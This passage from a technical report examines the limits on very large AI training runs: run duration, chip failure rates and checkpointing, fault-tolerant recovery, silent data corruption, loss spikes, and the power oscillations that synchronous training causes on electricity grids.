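Epoch AI's 90% range for the limit on training time is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects the trend to reach the limit around May 2027. Faster progress would lower the limit, to 4.6 months if algorithms improved tenfold a year. The estimate also assumes that a run can't change once it starts, though Epoch AI notes that developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort.

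The few runs with known durations, such as those of GPT-4 and MAI-Base-2, lasted about three months or less. Extending a 90-day run to 8.6 months would give 2.9 times the computation on the same chips, but that covers only about eight months of growth if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The extension would also raise the data-movement limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, because the limit rises with the square of the duration in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. Once runs reach that length, compute for a single run can grow only if developers use more or faster chips.

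## Failures, corrupted results and power swings

The limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated assume that no chip ever fails. In a real run on 16,000 chips, something fails every few hours. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops all the others, because they wait for its share of the gradients. Operators usually can't swap in a new chip during the run, because standard communication software locks the list of participants when it starts. They have to stop the whole job, rebuild the connections and reload the model from the last saved version.

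### How often something fails

The best-known record of interruptions comes from Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days of the run, and Data Center Dynamics lists the main causes in *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for a later Meta run.

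| Cause | Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | Later run, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 36 |
| Devices on the server's internal (PCIe) links | – | 122 |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical faults | 6 | 37 |
| All causes, including others | 419 | 678 |

The figure of 148 for faulty GPUs is doubtful, because the same list puts it at 30% of the total, which would be 126. Either way, faulty GPUs were the leading cause of failure in the first run and the fourth in the second. Between the runs, Meta had fixed specific faults and become quicker to remove malfunctioning GPUs. Memory became the biggest problem, and a firmware bug in solid-state drives added many new failures.

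Llama 3's training was interrupted once every 50,700 GPU-hours on average, or nearly six years of work by a single GPU. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every 30 minutes and a cluster of a million every 3 minutes.

It is unclear from Meta's later figures whether this estimate is too pessimistic. The 32,000-GPU run had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, that implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. But Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of one every 18 minutes at that size, and they don't explain the difference. A newer cluster may have had more early faults, or a network that spans several buildings may fail in ways that a smaller one doesn't. Scaled to a million chips, the two figures imply a failure every 2 to 5 minutes.

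### The cost of saving and restarting

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to resume training, including the parameters, the optimizer's records and the position in the training data. Saving often wastes time on saving, while saving rarely means that each failure destroys more work. If each save pauses training for s seconds, saves are T seconds apart and failures come every M seconds on average, then

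share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M)

The second term is the work that the chips have to repeat, which averages half an interval per failure. The total is smallest at the interval given by Young's formula:

T = √(2 × s × M)

At that interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2s/M). The table applies this formula to a 10-second save. Its last column adds the time lost if each restart takes 10 minutes, which was Meta's figure for about 100,000 GPUs.

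| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Also lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 7.9 minutes | 4% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 11% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 33% | Everything |

A training run on a million chips would lose a third of its time, not counting restarts. With restarts included, it would make almost no progress, because if failures occur at random, only about one 10-minute restart in 28 would finish before the next failure.

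Faster restarts would help, but some restart steps take longer as the cluster grows. Meta's engineers found that the software took 17 seconds to set up its connections on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Finding replacement machines could take up to five minutes, though keeping a few on standby removed most of that delay. With a 10-minute stop every 18 minutes, training could run only 44% of the time. A million-chip run therefore has to continue through most failures without a full restart.

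### Training through failures

The easiest improvement is to shorten the pause for each save. Microsoft AI did this for MAI-Base-1 with asynchronous checkpoints. Each server copied the model's state from its GPUs into its own main memory, and training resumed while a separate process wrote the copy to storage. If the pause fell to one second, the share of time lost on a million chips would drop from 33% to about 11%. But the best interval between saves would then be 19 seconds, and the storage system would have to finish each write in that time.

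Developers can also recover from a failure without going back to storage. Every copy of the model has the same parameters, so a healthy copy is an up-to-date backup of a failed one. Google used such in-memory copies to train its first Gemini models. Goodput, the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration, rose from 85% to 97% on the largest job, according to Google's report, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Gemini a Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models Training Infrastructure*.

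Recovery also requires spare chips nearby. Microsoft AI used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the rest in reserve. Google Cloud plans for a similar margin with its Ironwood TPUs, expecting 130 of the 144 blocks in a full system to be available 95% of the time. Both companies therefore set aside about a tenth of their chips, and goodput doesn't account for this unused capacity.

None of this stops a failure from halting the whole job. To prevent that, Meta divided about 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, the system drops its group and the other 11 continue. By the time the dropped group has rebuilt itself and can rejoin, its parameters are out of date because the others have kept training. It fetches the current parameters from a healthy group while the others work on the next batch. At the end of that step, it contributes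 a gradient of zero and receives the same combined update as the others, so all the groups have identical parameters again.

In Meta's analysis, a failure stops all the GPUs for 3 minutes and leaves 11 groups working for another 7. With a failure every 18 minutes, the system does useful work for

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80% of the time

The 80% figure is a large gain on 44%, but it is partly a forecast. In the one full-scale test, detecting and handling the failure took about 3 minutes, and rejoining took another 100 seconds. By the same arithmetic, those delays would give about 72%. Reaching 80% depends on fixing two causes of delay, and the team had not yet tested the fixes on the full cluster.

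Dropping groups also changes how much text the model is trained on in each step. To check whether this harms training, the team trained small mixture-of-experts models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three groups at a time, in some tests for thousands of steps. The loss fluctuated, but the team saw no clear difference by the end. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy groups removed much of the fluctuation.

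The same design wouldn't work unchanged on a million chips. With groups of the same size, a failure every 3 minutes and a 10-minute repair, three or four of about 120 groups would be missing at any time, removing less than 3% of the computing capacity. But each failure would also stop every group for 3 minutes, which would use up all the time between failures. To lose less than 10% of the run this way, the stop would have to last under 18 seconds, and Meta's system waits 60 seconds before treating a GPU as failed. Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets groups carry on without waiting for each other, would avoid the stop but has only been tested at a much smaller scale.

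In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that groups also hold parts of each other's data, so that the remaining groups can do a failed group's work within the same step. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, training finished in 40–50% less time than with ordinary replication. But the method requires two to three times the computation of an unprotected run, so it makes sense only if restarts would otherwise waste more than half the machine's capacity.

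### Results so far

Published results are much better than those calculated for a million chips, mostly because the runs were much smaller. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures for Llama 3 and for ByteRobust, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance. Google's *Gemini 2.5* describes a synchronous run on several 8,960-TPU pods in more than one data centre. The run continued with fewer chips after a local failure. *Gemini 2.5 tech report is out!* (Kellogg, 2025) gives its efficiency as 93%, apparently the share of time the chips spent computing.

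| Run | Chips | Useful share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | Over 90% |
| ByteRobust, three months | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | 93% |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 GB200s | 90.0% |
| Meta, full restarts | About 100,000 H100s | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, dropping groups | About 100,000 H100s | 80% (calculated) |

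The developers don't all measure the same thing. MAI-Base-1 looks worst among the completed runs partly because Microsoft AI also counts the time lost when the chips keep working but slow down. These slowdowns accounted for 18 of the 51 hours of overhead. Training wasn't advancing at all for another 14 hours, and repeated work took 6.5. Without the slowdowns, goodput would have been about 93%.

Nothing in the table suggests that failures prevent training on tens of thousands of chips. Meta doubled the size of its cluster after Llama 3 and lost a smaller share of its training time. Goodput drops steeply at 100,000 chips, but that result reflects one company's restart time and failure rate. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs but has not published its goodput.

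### Chips that give wrong answers

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error, which makes the fault harder to notice than if the chip had stopped. Factory tests miss some of these chips because the defect appears only under heavy loads such as training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause in the Llama 3 run and Google's estimate of one event every week or two in Gemini training.

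The damage from a corrupted result varies widely. A slightly wrong gradient may have no noticeable effect once it is averaged with those from the other copies of the model. A very wrong one distorts the average, which changes every copy in the same way, so comparing the copies afterwards doesn't reveal the error. The worst errors produce "not a number" (NaN) values, which spread through later calculations until the run fails. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to a single expert in one layer, and engineers identified the server that held it.

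Finding the faulty server is slow. Meta traced the 37 numerical interruptions in its later run to seven servers, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. At Llama 3's rate, a million chips would have such an interruption every 3.5 hours, so new ones would occur before engineers had found the cause of earlier ones.

The most promising remedy is to make training repeatable. Two healthy machines that start from the same state and process the same data should then produce results that are identical to the last bit, so any difference exposes a bad chip. Meta built a test that trains on one server several times and compares the saved states. Microsoft AI made all of MAI-Base-1's pretraining repeatable, and after each restart it checked the loss on repeated steps against the original record. Repeatability makes training somewhat slower, because the chips have to add numbers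 in a fixed order and can't use certain network shortcuts.

### Chips that run slowly

A slow chip can delay thousands of others, though it does not harm the model. It is hard to find because all the chips appear slow while they wait for it. Meta's diagnostic software looks for the GPU that spends the least time in data exchanges, because a slow GPU joins each exchange last and so waits least. A full analysis takes under 5 seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs. The same software diagnoses jobs that have stopped. When the engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 such failures in smaller jobs, it identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

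Heat and power limits can slow training even when no hardware is defective. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock speeds in the midday heat. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that if a job has to use less power, slowing every GPU a little reduces the job's speed less than slowing a few GPUs a lot.

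### Loss spikes

Training sometimes goes wrong even when every chip works properly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines a loss spike as a sudden rise in a loss that had been falling, with no recovery for some time. Engineers then usually go back to an earlier checkpoint. Many people also use the term for brief jumps that correct themselves, which are common and often harmless.

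Marin, an open-source project, reported spikes in training loss for its 32-billion-parameter model. The loss spiked far more often than it had for the project's 8-billion-parameter model, though for about 70,000 steps it always recovered. The team noticed that unusually large gradients tended to come just before a spike, so at step 56,400 it reduced the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. It later also limited the size of parameter updates and skipped steps whose updates were abnormal. These measures made the spikes milder but didn't stop them, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer keep the run stable.

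Rebuilding the optimizer's records helped for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. Switching to the Muon optimizer also failed, though the team hadn't tuned it properly. The team fixed the problem by adding QK-Norm, a change to the model that rescales the numbers attention multiplies together so that their products can't become extremely large. It kept the model's other parameters from step 80,000. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared. The model then trained on another 3.7 trillion tokens.

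The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less stable. Llama 3 405B had few loss spikes and needed no intervention, apparently without QK-Norm, and Marin's trial of a 70-billion-parameter model was also stable. Marin's team thinks the right settings might have made QK-Norm unnecessary. Failed repairs do cost more on larger clusters. At $2 per chip-hour, a day of them on a million chips would cost $48 million.

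The training loss can also rise suddenly without the model getting worse. Late in the run, Marin's training loss rose and stayed higher, while the loss on separate test text didn't change. The team blamed its method of shuffling the data, which had put similar documents close together. A better shuffle removed the problem.

### Why power demand swings

Synchronous training also causes swings in a cluster's electricity demand, because the chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power use falls by 80% almost instantly when it pauses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them pausing together would cut demand by up to 56 megawatts, and a million would cut it by up to 560. Developers reduce the swings by overlapping communication with calculation, but Meta still saw changes of tens of megawatts when training Llama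 3. Running models for users doesn't produce the same pattern, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

The frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size. Electricity grids have natural frequencies at which small, repeated disturbances build into large ones. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia found that most of the power fluctuation in a real training job was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines can resonate below 1 cycle a second, and neighbouring power plants between about 1 and 2.5. From about 7 cycles a second upwards, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues.

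In 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off power oscillations with a driving force of about 200 megawatts. They caused no serious disruption, but a million H100s could produce a driving force nearly three times as large.

Grid operators have already measured power oscillations near data centres. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a year of records from Dominion, an American utility, contained a regular oscillation of about 0.4 cycles a second, which people first mistook for a grid fault. Another oscillation, at nearly 15 cycles a second, lasted about two hours and came from a data centre's backup power units rather than from training.

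### Ways to smooth the demand

The quickest remedy is to give the chips filler work during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU and runs matrix multiplications when its activity drops. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, but it wasted energy and used many CPUs for monitoring, and a crash in the filler program could stop the training job.

Meta's version runs all the time but yields the chip when it detects that the real work needs it. It can make an idle GB200 draw nearly 800 watts. On a large training cluster, it removed the pulses completely and reduced speed by less than 3%. In the test with 98,000 GPUs, it also added 45 seconds to the stop after a failure.

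Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200. Operators can limit how fast power rises or falls and set a minimum power level during a job. In a simulation with the minimum at its highest setting, 90% of the chip's rated power, the job used 10.5% more energy. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so power can vary by 20% of the rated level. For a million GB200s rated at 1,200 watts each, that is 240 megawatts, slightly more than the Florida plant. The function also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years of service, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates one to two years and recommends software instead.

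Storing energy wastes much less of it. Batteries or capacitors in each rack charge while the chips pause and discharge when they resume, which also lowers peak power draw. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of storage per GPU, which cut the average peak by 30% in a test. But 65 joules can replace 1,000 watts for only 65 milliseconds, so this much storage can't smooth out the power swing from a half-second pause.

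Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storing energy in the racks to smooth the repeated swings, and controlling the GPUs at the start and end of a job, when the change lasts too long for any affordable storage to cover. They would add a monitor that watches for dangerous frequencies and, if the other measures fail, slows the job or disconnects part of it. Failures make jobs stop and restart more often. A million-chip run that stopped completely at each failure would drop its power load about 20 times an hour, and NVIDIA notes that power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.
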